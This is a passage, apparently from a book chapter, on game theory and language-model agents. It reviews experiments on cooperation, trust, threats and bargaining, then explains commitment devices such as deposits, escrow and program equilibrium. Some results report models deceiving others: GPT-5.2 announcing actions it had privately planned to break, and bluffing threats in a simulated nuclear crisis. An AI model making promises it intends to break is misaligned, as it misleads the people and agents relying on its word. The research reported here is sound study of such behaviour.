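So far, we have assumed that we know what an agent wants, but we don't know this for a language model. Its developer trained it on text and on judgments of good answers, and its user adds a prompt, which may tell it to score as many points as possible. To learn whether the model would deliver after being paid, or cut off a buyer at a loss to itself, we have to observe how it plays.

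In the experiments below, the models can sometimes talk, but they can't sign contracts or bind themselves in any other way. Each result applies to a particular model, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

### Taking the money in a centipede game

The centipede game is the most direct test of backward induction. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, gave eight models a six-move version. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each move. On each turn, a player can either pass or take three quarters of the pot, which ends the game and leaves the rest to the other player.

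| Move | Player | Gets by taking | Gets if it passes and the other then takes | Chance of another pass at which passing pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30 | 20 | 14% |
| 2 | B | 60 | 30 | 33% |
| 3 | A | 90 | 40 | 45% |
| 4 | B | 120 | 50 | 54% |
| 5 | A | 150 | 60 | never |
| 6 | B | 180 | – | never |

The last column assumes that the player cares only about its own points and takes at its next turn. If B also passes at the sixth move, both get nothing in one version of the game. In the other version they split the pot evenly, which gives neither more than 140. Under backward induction, A takes 30 at once in both versions.

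Saponara and colleagues described each of the six decisions to the models and used the probabilities for the first token of the answer to measure how likely the models were to take. They turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the results show the models' immediate answers.

| Model | Chance of taking |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-31B | Near certainty at most moves |
| GPT-5.4 | Certainty from the third move on |
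| GPT-5.4 Mini, Llama-3.3-70B | Drops at the fourth move, and at the sixth if the pot is split at the end |
| GPT-5.1 | Zero throughout if the pot is split at the end; otherwise rises sharply in the second half |

A model can take at every move without understanding the game, because taking brings points now. This may explain why the models in the first row seem to have mastered backward induction. GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5.4 Mini passed a comprehension test on the rules less than 23 percent of the time, while most of the other models passed it more than 97 percent of the time.

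GPT-5.1's play is easier to interpret. The sixth move is the last, so B only has to compare 180 for taking with at most 140 from an even split if it passes. At the fifth move, A gets 150 by taking and at most 140 by passing, even if B passes too. Neither choice requires backward induction, and trust in the other player can't justify passing at either move. GPT-5.1 passed at both, so it either gave weight to something besides its own points or failed to compare the numbers. It did respond somewhat to the payoffs, since it became much more likely to take late in the game when the last pass would leave both players with nothing.

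GPT-5.4 came out less than six months after GPT-5.1 and played very differently. Saponara and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have corrected a tendency to please users, but this is a guess.

### Cooperation in the last round

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Many were prisoner's dilemmas or similar games lasting ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

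| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 2.7% | Below 2.7% |

People in similar experiments typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 treats cooperation as valuable in itself, and that Gemini 3 Pro builds a reputation and exploits it at the end. The models' written explanations fit this reading. The Claude models mention fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round, while the Gemini 3 models write about trust until round nine and about defecting in round ten. But Affonso also says the design can't rule out that the Claude models are just not inclined to apply backward induction to cooperation.

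Cooperation in the last round doesn't show whether a model can reason backward from the tenth round to the first. The tenth-round choice needs no backward reasoning, because the model only has to compare the payoffs: defecting yields 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. A model that still cooperates may be giving weight to the other player's payoff, or it may be failing to account for the round being the last.

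A model may also follow the same rule in the last round as in earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after its opponent had defected. If 59 percent of its opponents cooperated in round nine, this rule alone would make it cooperate in about 57 percent of last rounds (0.59 × 92.8 + 0.41 × 4.5). The drop from nearly 100 percent would then be due to the mix of opponents, not the approaching end.

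Gemini 3 Pro's results are just as ambiguous about backward induction. Its last-round defection shows that it noticed the end and took the higher payoff. A selfish player that reasoned all the way back, and expected its opponent to do the same, would have defected from the first round. But Affonso's nine frontier models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, played only against programs with fixed strategies. One of these was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous move. Gemini 3 Pro's pattern of cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting is the best reply to tit-for-tat. It earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points, while always cooperating earns 30 and always defecting earns 14. To test backward induction, we would need to take a model that reliably defects in the last round and observe its earlier moves against an opponent that it expects to reason the same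 way.

Some direct evidence suggests that a model can respond to the idea of a last round without tracking when it comes. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had models from the older Qwen 2.5 family play a game in which four players contribute to a common fund over ten rounds. The models gave more when the game had no fixed end than when it did. But they did not give less when the prompt announced the last round, even though a player gets back only 0.4 of each token it gives. Teo concludes that the models respond to the type of game and don't work out what follows from their position in it. The study is a working draft, and its largest model, with 32 billion parameters, is small by current standards.

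The client's risk depends on which explanation is right. If a provider's model places value on the client's payoff, its promise to deliver is credible even for the last job. But if the model delivers only because it fails to account for the job being the last, then a more careful model, or the same model with a reminder in its prompt, might not deliver.

Affonso's data also show which models punish defection. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 83.6 percent of the time after cooperation and 0.3 percent after defection, so an opponent that defects loses its cooperation almost permanently. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after defection (22.2 percent) than after cooperation (14.3 percent), which would give an opponent that noticed this a reason to defect.

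The results also suggest that an agent's rate of cooperation can change a lot when a firm replaces the model behind it. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 percent of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6.3 percent. Google's models moved in the opposite direction, from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso ran the nine frontier models only once on each combination of game and opponent, so their figures are less precise than those for the smaller models.

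### What a model does once it has been trusted

The trust game, a standard experiment, has the same structure as the advance-payment game. One player decides whether to invest, and if it does, the other decides whether to share the proceeds or keep them all. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) compares how GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played this game with how 112 people played it in an earlier study.

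In three of the six versions, both players get 30 points if the first doesn't invest. If it does, and the second keeps everything, the second gets 90 and the first gets 10. The versions differ in how much each player gets if the second shares:

| Points for each if the second player shares | People who share | GPT-4o shares |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18% | 88% |
| 60 | 25% | 98% |
| 70 | 40% | 98% |

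Over all six versions, people shared 33 percent of the time and GPT-4o 95 percent. If GPT-4o delivered at that rate in the advance-payment game, the client should pay, since it needs only a 57 percent chance of delivery. However, the second player in the trust game hasn't promised anything, so the experiment shows how often the model shares when trusted, not whether a promise would change its behavior.

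People shared more often when sharing cost them less. GPT-4o's answers depended much less on the cost, and they stayed the same when Lu and colleagues raised the stated value of a point from 50 cents to $5,000. The money was hypothetical, and there were no later rounds. But in a prisoner's dilemma in which the players moved in turn, the model cooperated 98 percent of the time after the other player cooperated and only 2 percent of the time after the other player defected.

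OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, by contrast, hardly cooperated in any of these situations, as subgame perfection predicts for players who care only about their own points. A client that knew it was dealing with one of them would therefore not pay.

Lu and colleagues also used the ultimatum game, which tests the implicit threat to refuse an unequal offer. One player proposes to divide 100 points either equally or in its own favour, and if the other refuses, both get 10. A player who refuses a share of 15 gives up 5 points, so the threat to refuse it is not credible if that player wants only points. GPT-4o refused it 46 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for people. A proposer that knew this would expect 0.54 × 85 + 0.46 × 10 = 50.5 points from the unequal split, hardly more than the 50 it gets from an equal one. The threat protected GPT-4o only from this split,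 the most unequal of the six. When the smaller share was 20, GPT-4o refused only 4 percent of the time, so the proposer could expect about 77 points from the unequal split.

### Working out a model's payoffs from its play

One possible explanation for GPT-4o's behavior is that its payoffs differ from those in the prompt, and that we only need to find out what they are. Lu and colleagues fitted a formula that economists use for people. It starts with a player's own points and subtracts an amount for each point the player is behind (envy) or ahead (guilt), with a small further term for following a moral rule. They estimated GPT-4o's envy at 0.04 and its guilt at 0.61, compared with 0.16 and 0.24 for people.

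We can put these numbers into the advance-payment game, leaving out the moral term. A provider that keeps the money ends up 8 points ahead of the client, so keeping it is worth 4 − 0.61 × 8 = −0.88 to a player with GPT-4o's parameters. If it delivers, it ends up 1 point behind, which is worth 2 − 0.04 = 1.96, so its promise to deliver is credible.

But a much simpler rule, "cooperate with anyone who cooperates", explains the same choices. With the payoffs in the table above, a player with a guilt of 0.61 values keeping everything at 90 − 0.61 × 80, or about 41 points, so it should share whenever sharing brings more than that. In the trust games sharing never brought less than 50, and the lowest comparable figure in the prisoner's dilemmas was 45. Both explanations therefore made the same predictions about what GPT-4o would do after the other player had trusted it. Their predictions would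 differ in a game where sharing brought only 35, because a player with that much guilt would keep everything and a player following the simple rule would still share. Lu and colleagues describe their estimates as a summary of behaviour within an assumed formula, not as the model's true preferences.

Asking a model directly doesn't work well either. Saponara and colleagues gave their eight models a questionnaire in which respondents divide points between themselves and someone else. Reversing the order of the options changed the answers. GPT-5.4 looked self-interested when it answered as a participant and prosocial when it predicted what a participant would choose. On average, the answers did not explain how the models played the centipede game.

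The prompt had a clearer effect. When Saponara and colleagues showed a model the answers a real person had given and told it to act on them, it generally took the money less often if the person was more prosocial. So a model can act on preferences it is given, even if it has no stable ones of its own. This makes it harder to judge an agent by the model it runs on, because a buyer's agent that learns the supplier uses GPT-5.4 still doesn't know what the supplier wrote in the prompt.

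A better test would vary the payoffs until the model changes its choice. In the advance-payment game, for example, we could raise the provider's cost of doing the job from 2 towards 4 and note the cost at which the model stops delivering. If that cost stayed about the same however we worded the prompt, we would have some reason to attribute payoffs to the model. If the model never stopped, or stopped at a different cost each time, we could still record its behaviour, but we would have no reliable payoffs to use in backward induction.

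### Announcements that models had already planned to break

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models do what they said they would do, whereas many benchmarks, such as CoopEval, measure whether models cooperate. Five agents played ten rounds of a game. In each round, the agents first wrote a private plan, then announced in turn what they would do, and finally chose their actions at the same time. The announcements were not binding, but all the agents saw afterwards who had kept to theirs.

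How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (weakest link) | 96.7% (diner's dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% (weakest link) | 61.9% (volunteer's dilemma) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% (tragedy of the commons) | 98.6% (El Farol bar) |

In the weakest-link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so the players benefit greatly from telling each other the truth. Two of the three models were most honest in this game, which fits the theory that communication works when interests align. In the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. Each does better by ordering the expensive meal, but all do worse if everyone orders it. A player who promises to order the cheap meal therefore has an incentive to break that promise.

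GPT-5.2 almost always broke such promises. It announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one, and since all five agents did this, each earned 2 points when it could have earned 3. Llama-4-Maverick broke its announcements just as often, in 98.4 percent of cases, but it announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, which is closer to not carrying out a threat. Its groups earned 2.99. The rate of broken announcements therefore doesn't show whether they hurt anyone.

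Where a model broke its announcements most often, its private plan had usually been to break them. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama had planned to break more than 90 percent of the announcements they broke. But in the volunteer's dilemma, where one player has to bear a cost or everyone loses, GPT-5.2 had planned to break only 4.5 percent of the ones it broke. It seems mostly to have changed its plan after hearing from the other players.

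These figures depend partly on how the experiment was set up. The models were told in the prompt to maximise their outcome. They had to state separately what they planned to do and what they planned to say, a format that suggests the two might differ, and they saw their own plan again before the final choice. Shi and colleagues also warn that a written plan may not reflect how the model arrives at its choice, and they caution against treating their rates as estimates for agents in real use.

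Some models became more honest as they saw the consequences. In a game about contributing to a common fund, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and 10 percent or fewer by the ninth or tenth. But greater honesty did not always lead to cooperation. When a single Claude agent played the diner's dilemma with four GPT-5.2 agents, both models at first announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they announced the expensive meal and ordered it. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness had risen from 1.3 to about 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, but they still earned 2 points each.

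Models that treat announcements differently can harm each other. A single Llama agent tended to order the cheap meal when the other agents announced that they would, but the others then ordered the expensive one. Llama acted like a client who pays whenever a provider promises to deliver. It earned 0.82 per round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which averaged 2.37, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, which averaged 2.62. The gap lasted all ten rounds. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else, because the extra promises gave it more false information to act on.

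### Threats between simulated nuclear powers

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) contains a large collection of threats between language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model forecast its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne scored them on a scale up to 1,000.

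Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". On the next turn, the opponent de-escalated after 77 of them (27 percent) and stayed where it was or escalated after the other 208.

Some of the 73 percent of threats counted as failures may have worked. Many threats aim to stop the opponent from going further, and Payne counts these as failures even when the opponent stays where it is. We also don't know how many of the 77 opponents would have de-escalated without being threatened. The scale included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them in any game, so a threat that demanded a concession could not succeed, however credible it was.

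GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats, Claude Sonnet 4 made 34, and Gemini 3 Flash made 10. According to Payne, GPT-5.2 consistently failed to back its threats with action, while Claude's actions stayed closer to its words. In one game, GPT-5.2 warned that it would respond to further advances or nuclear attacks with "appropriate measures". At the time, it was only making nuclear gestures, while Claude was already using nuclear weapons on a limited scale. Claude concluded that GPT-5.2 lacked resolve and went on to win.

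Payne supports the contrast with examples, not with a count of how many threats each model carried out. There are figures for a broader question, which is how often an action matched the intention that the model had announced for that turn:

| Model | Action matched the announcement | Went further | Fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
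| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

By this measure GPT-5.2 was slightly more reliable than Claude. When their actions didn't match their announcements, GPT-5.2 more often did less than it had announced and Claude more often did more, so opponents could treat Claude's announcements as a minimum. Even so, the two models' threats had about the same immediate effect, with opponents de-escalating after 29 percent of Claude's and 27 percent of GPT-5.2's.

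Opponents could also read too much into a record of bluffing. In a game with a fixed last turn, GPT-5.2 announced a serious escalation on turn 18 and then did very little. On turn 19 it announced a large nuclear campaign, at 725 on the scale, and carried it out exactly as announced. One of the simulation's random accidents then turned the campaign into all-out war. Gemini had predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back, and lost. Across all its games against other models, GPT-5.2 won none of those without a deadline and 75 percent of those with one. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole change to the deadline.

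These results don't show which threats were credible in the sense of subgame perfection. The models chose their actions simultaneously within each turn. Payne designed it this way because letting them move in turn would have reduced the crisis to a simple backward-induction problem. A model could still make a threat about the next turn, when both sides had seen what the other did. But only the side that had an accident knew it was an accident, so its opponent couldn't be sure which actions were deliberate. Most importantly, the simulation tracked territory and military strength but didn't assign payoffs to each combination of actions, so we can't work out whether GPT-5.2 would have gained or lost by carrying out a given threat. When it backed down, it may have been acting in its own interest, as the supplier does when it continues the service.

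### Holding out in a negotiation

In Rubinstein's bargaining model, the two sides agree in the first round. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller who made alternating offers. Only the buyer knew how strong demand for the product was. Some delay is rational in this setting because an offer or a refusal can reveal what the buyer knows. The results should therefore be compared with a version of the theory that allows for private information, which predicts an average of 1.25 rounds.

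The models reached a deal in 98.9 percent of the negotiations and took 2.98 rounds on average. Their contracts achieved 95.4 percent of the greatest possible joint profit if we ignore the cost of waiting, but the delay cost them between 21 and 34 percent of that profit, depending on how patient the two sides were. The strongest models, such as GPT-5.2, took 3.25 rounds, compared with 2.75 for the weakest, but reached more efficient contracts. They seem to have used refusals to search for a better deal, even when, in theory, they should have settled.

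The weakest models had a more basic problem. In 19.2 percent of their negotiations, one side accepted a contract on which it lost money, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle group and zero for the strongest models. To refuse such a contract, an agent only has to compare it with no deal, which takes no backward induction or guess about the other side. If an agent can't make this comparison reliably, its counterpart can get more than it should without making any threat.

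As in Rubinstein's model, patience was the main influence on how the two sides divided the profit, accounting for about 90 percent of the variation in the division that the experiment was designed to produce. The developer also mattered, which no version of the theory predicts. When two copies of a model negotiated with each other, the buyer received on average 40 percent of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. The wording of the prompt may matter as much. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* describes prompting strategy as a central influence on results, citing a competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues in which agents instructed by 286 people held 182,812 negotiations.

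A firm sets its agent's patience in the prompt and can misstate it, telling the agent that waiting costs almost nothing even if every day of delay is expensive. In Rubinstein's model, a player who seems more patient always gets a better deal, but in the experiment the most profitable setting depended on the language model and on whether it was buying or selling. The prompts told both agents how patient each of them was, so neither had any reason to doubt the other's patience. In a real negotiation, a supplier's agent's claim to be in no hurry isn't credible unless the buyer's agent can check its instructions.

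## How can an AI system bind itself in advance?

The language models in those experiments could announce what they would do, but they had no way to bind themselves to do it. A commitment device binds a player by removing one of its later options, or changing that option's payoff, before the other side decides. This creates a new game, and subgame perfection applies to it as before. The player still does whatever is best when the time comes, but the device has changed what is best, so the player doesn't have to become resolute or adopt a different theory of rational choice.

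### Deposits and stakes

Suppose the provider in the advance-payment game hands a deposit of 3 to a third party before the client decides whether to pay. The third party returns the deposit unless the provider takes the payment and doesn't deliver.

```
Provider
 |-- no deposit --> Client does not pay ............... (0, 0)
 |-- deposit of 3 --> Client
                       |-- does not pay ............... (0, 0)
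                       |-- pays --> Provider
                                     |-- deliver ...... (3, 2)
                                     |-- keep money ... (-4, 1)
```

Once the client has paid, the provider gets 2 by delivering and only 1 by keeping the money without delivering, because it would lose the deposit. It therefore delivers, so the client does better to pay, and the provider does better to leave the deposit than to go without the job. Any deposit above 2 works, because the provider would gain 2 by cheating, while a deposit of 1.9 would still leave it better off cheating.

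The deposit has to be larger if breaches are hard to prove. If the third party can prove a breach with probability *q*, a cheating provider expects to lose only *q* times the deposit, so the deposit must exceed 2/*q*. If the third party can prove only half of all breaches, the deposit must exceed 4.

The third party may also wrongly take the deposit from an honest provider, with probability *f*. The deposit must then exceed 2/(*q* − *f*). If *q* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.1, the deposit must be just over 5, and an honest provider loses about 0.5 on average, a quarter of its profit. If *f* is more than half of *q*, any deposit large enough to deter cheating makes an honest provider lose more on average than it earns from the job.

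A stake can also make the supplier's threat credible, by the same arithmetic. Suppose the supplier gives a third party a stake of 3, which the supplier loses if it continues the service after the buyer refuses. Continuing then yields 2 − 3 = −1 and cutting off yields 0, so the supplier would cut the buyer off. The buyer gets 0 by refusing and 2 by accepting, so it accepts. Any stake above 2 is enough to make the threat credible. If the third party collects the stake only half the time, the stake must again exceed 4.

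The deposit creates a surplus of 5, while the stake only transfers 3 from the buyer to the supplier. The supplier would pay up to 3 to have someone hold its stake, and the buyer would pay up to 3 to prevent that.

### Taking the option away

The supplier could instead set its system to shut down automatically if the buyer refuses, and the provider could use software that releases the finished work as soon as payment arrives. Neither would then have a later decision to make.

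Software that delivers automatically works even if nobody knows how strong the temptation to keep the money will be. If the provider's cost rises from 2 to 4, the software still delivers, but a deposit of 3 no longer works, because the provider gets 0 from delivering and 1 from keeping the money.

The drawback of an automatic shutdown is that it also acts when everyone would prefer that it didn't. If the buyer refuses by mistake, the shutdown makes the buyer lose 5 and the supplier lose 2. A supplier with a stake of 3 would also cut the buyer off at these payoffs. But if the buyer later became worth 10 to the supplier, the supplier could give up the stake and continue, which an automatic shutdown wouldn't allow.

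### Escrow and payments that depend on the result

With escrow, the client gives its payment of 4 to a third party, which passes it to the provider on delivery and otherwise returns it. The provider then gets 2 by delivering and 0 by not delivering, so its promise is credible without a deposit, and the client does not risk losing its payment.

Escrow's weak point is deciding whether the provider has delivered. If the client alone decides, it can receive work worth 7, deny this and get its 4 back, ending up with 7 instead of 3. The provider foresees this and doesn't do the work. If the escrow agent instead keeps the money until both sides agree, the client gains nothing by lying. But it also loses nothing, so it can threaten to withhold its consent unless the provider gives it a discount. As with the offer of no licences, a threat can be credible if its maker loses nothing by carrying it out.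 Escrow works better if the agent can check the work itself, for instance by running tests on software.

The client could also bind itself by committing to a bonus for delivery. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a leader that can commit both to its own actions and to payments that depend on the outcome. To get another player to take a particular action, the leader must pay the difference between that player's payoff from its best alternative and its payoff from the desired action. A provider that already holds the client's 4 gets 4 if it doesn't deliver and 2 if it does, so the bonus must be 4 − 2 = 2.

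A bonus just above 2 therefore works as well as a deposit just above 2. But the client has to pay the bonus every time, which leaves it with less than 1 of its gain of 3, whereas an honest provider gets its deposit back. The client would do better to pay nothing in advance and commit to paying 4 on delivery.

In some games a leader needs both kinds of commitment. In an example of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's, the leader chooses the column, the follower chooses the row, and the leader's payoff comes first:

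| | Leader plays Top | Leader plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| **Follower plays Left** | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Follower plays Middle** | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| **Follower plays Right** | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Without commitments, the leader plays Bottom, the follower answers with Middle, and the leader gets 0. Suppose the leader instead commits to playing Top a third of the time and to paying the follower 1 whenever the result is Bottom and Left. Each of the follower's options then gives it 2/3 on average, so it is willing to choose Left, and the leader gets 1/3. A slightly larger payment would make the follower strictly prefer Left. If the leader could only randomise or only pay, it would get at most 0.

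### Paying to get out

A binding promise can become a burden if circumstances change. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the provider's cost will be 12 instead of 2, more than the job is worth to the client. A provider that must deliver regardless earns 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (4 − 12) = 1 on average. If the contract lets it withdraw by returning the client's payment of 4 and paying 3 more, it earns 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = 1.5 on average, and the client gains 3 whether the provider delivers or withdraws. The promise is still credible when the cost is 2, because the provider would earn 2 by delivering and lose 3 by withdrawing.

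The contract could instead list the events that release the provider. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) gives three reasons why this is hard for software agents. Their owners may not foresee all the relevant events, the number of combinations of events quickly becomes unmanageable, and a side that alone can observe an event may lie about it. A withdrawal penalty avoids these problems because each side decides for itself whether leaving is worth the price, and nobody has to verify its reason.

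Such a penalty can make a deal possible where a fully binding contract can't. In Sandholm and Lesser's main example, a contractor needs a task done and will later find someone else to do it for a price between 0 and 100, all equally likely. A contractee could do the task but will later get an outside offer between 0 and 110 for the same work. If they wait, the contractor expects to pay 50 and the contractee expects to earn 55, so no fixed price suits both.

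They can still agree on a price of 52.5 if the contractor can withdraw by paying a penalty of 30 and the contractee by paying 20. The contractor withdraws if it finds a price below 22.5. Its expected cost falls from 50 to about 45.8, and the contractee's expected income rises from 55 to about 61.7.

In this example, the contractee withdraws only if its outside offer is above 87, even though any offer above 72.5 would cover the penalty and still beat the contract. It holds out because it must decide first, and if it stays, there is a 22.5 percent chance that the contractor will withdraw, which would free the contractee and pay it 30. As a result, a contract can survive even when both sides would be better off if one of them paid to end it. Sandholm and Lesser nevertheless prove that, under fairly mild conditions on the outside offers, some contract with withdrawal penalties is better for both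 sides than any fully binding one.

### Mediators and programs that read each other

A mediator makes moves on behalf of any player that asks it to, following a plan it has published in advance. In the advance-payment game, the plan could be to pay and deliver if both sides delegate, and otherwise to do neither. If the client delegates, the provider gets 2 by delegating and 0 by staying out. If the provider delegates, the client gets 3 by delegating and at most 0 by staying out. The players don't have to trust each other, but both must trust the mediator, and it must be able to do the provider's work.

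Computer programs don't need the mediator if they can read each other. In program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code before acting. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) describes his solution to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

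For the advance-payment game, the program would need instructions for both roles. If the other program is the same as this one, it pays as the client and delivers as the provider; otherwise it does neither. A provider that submitted any other program would get 0 instead of 2, and a client that did so would get at most 0 instead of 3. Code can also make threats credible. If a buyer can read in the supplier's program that a refusal triggers a cut-off, it has a strong reason to accept.

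Requiring identical code is fragile, because one extra space would end the cooperation. A program could instead run the other to see what it would do, but if both do this, neither ever finishes. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend a solution by Caspar Oesterheld, in which a program occasionally cooperates without running the other, so the chain of simulations ends.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also let programs reveal secrets conditionally. In one of their examples, a country could avoid a war by letting a rival's inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point. The country would gain by admitting inspectors only if the rival's program is committed to not exploiting that weak point. They present all this as an upper limit on what transparent agents could achieve, and said in 2022 that existing systems had no such abilities.

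The devices differ in what they depend on:

| Device | What must be observable | Who enforces it | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit or stake | Whether the provider delivered, or the supplier continued | Whoever holds the money | Breach and lose the money, or persuade the holder to return it |
| Automatic action | The payment or refusal that triggers it | The software | Changing or stopping the software |
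| Escrow | Delivery | The escrow agent | Usually the consent of both sides |
| Outcome-dependent payment | The outcome | A court, or a program that holds the money | The consent of the player due to receive it |
| Withdrawal penalty | The withdrawal and the payment, but not the reason | A court, or whoever holds the money | Paying the agreed price |
| Mediator | The mediator's plan and who has delegated | The mediator, by making the moves | None once it has moved |
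| Programs that read each other | The code that will really run | The computer that runs them | None, unless an owner can swap the program after the inspection |

### Committing first, and being seen to

In 1934 the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg showed that a firm can gain by fixing its output before its rival does, because the rival then has to adapt. A supplier with a stake gains in the same way, because it has in effect moved first and the buyer can only choose its best reply. But moving first can also be a disadvantage, as when someone commits to "rock" in rock-paper-scissors and loses. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that a leader does at least as well as in its best Nash equilibrium if it can commit to randomising, but may do worse if it can commit only to a single action.

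All this assumes that the follower sees the commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of moving first disappears if the follower has even a slight chance of misreading the leader's move.

We can see why in the advance-payment game. Suppose the provider can bind itself to deliver, and the client gets a report on whether it has done so, which is wrong 1 percent of the time. If the provider were certain to bind itself, the client would know that any unfavourable report was an error and would pay regardless of the report. But then the provider could secretly leave itself free, take the payment and get 4 instead of 2. So the provider can't be certain to bind itself in equilibrium. In any equilibrium where neither side randomises, the client never pays, even if the report is wrong only one time in a million.

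The supplier's threat is less exposed to this problem. If the buyer will accept whatever it sees, the supplier gets 5 with or without a stake, so secretly dropping the stake would save it only the cost of tying up the money.

*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, a reply to Bagwell, shows that his conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. It proves that when the noise is small, the game he analysed always has a randomised equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation. Our example also has one, in which the provider binds itself 99.2 percent of the time. The client always pays after a favourable report. An unfavourable report is then wrong with probability 4/7, which makes the client indifferent between paying and not paying, and it pays 49 percent of the time. The client averages about 2.95 and the provider 1.99, compared with 3 and 2 under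 perfect observation.

The experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested four versions of a game like Bagwell's, with signals of different quality, and found no support for his prediction among experienced players.

A related problem arises if observing the leader is costly for the follower. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, including Stackelberg's, even a small cost leaves both players with the same payoffs as if the follower could see nothing. In the advance-payment game, commitment can still work. If checking costs the client 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which the provider binds itself 97.5 percent of the time and the client checks half the time, paying without a check otherwise. The provider still averages 2 and the client about 2.83.

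*Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) also finds a randomised equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment, in contests where the second mover chooses how precise a signal to buy. But our game, with either noise or a checking cost, still has an equilibrium in which the provider never binds itself and the client never pays. An agent that wants its commitment to influence others should therefore make it as cheap and easy to verify as it can.

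### How language models use these mechanisms

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, compared four mechanisms with the same set of models. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning (counted as two models), GPT-4o and the small Qwen3-30B. The prompts told each of them to maximise its own points. They played four games in which everyone gains if all cooperate, but each player is tempted not to:

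- In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2.
- In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers choose a price from 2 to 5, and the cheaper one takes 2 from the other.
- In the trust game, unlike the version described earlier, both players choose at the same time.

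Under *repetition*, the same players met again with a stated probability of 80 percent and saw the last three rounds. Under *reputation*, they met new partners each round and saw those partners' recent records. In one version, they also saw the records of the partners' earlier partners. Under *mediation*, each model proposed a plan for a mediator, and under *contracts*, each proposed a set of payments between the players. The models voted on the proposals and then played under the winning one, though they could still decline to delegate to the mediator or to accept the contract.

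Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. If a combination of actions would make every player better off than in some Nash equilibrium of the original game, then each mechanism has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that gives the players those better payoffs. For repetition and reputation, another round must be likely enough, and for reputation players also need the fuller records.

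In each case, the proof has everyone play its part and return to the bad equilibrium if anybody deviates. A mediator can carry out this plan for the players by cooperating only if all have delegated to it. A contract works more directly, by changing the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could require each player to pay the other 1.5 if the other cooperates. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each player gets 2. A player that defects alone gets only 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and a player whose partner defects gets 1.5 by cooperating but 1 by defecting, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

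Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected nearly every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games. We can express the average payoffs as percentages, where 0 is what the players get if all defect and 100 what they get if all cooperate:

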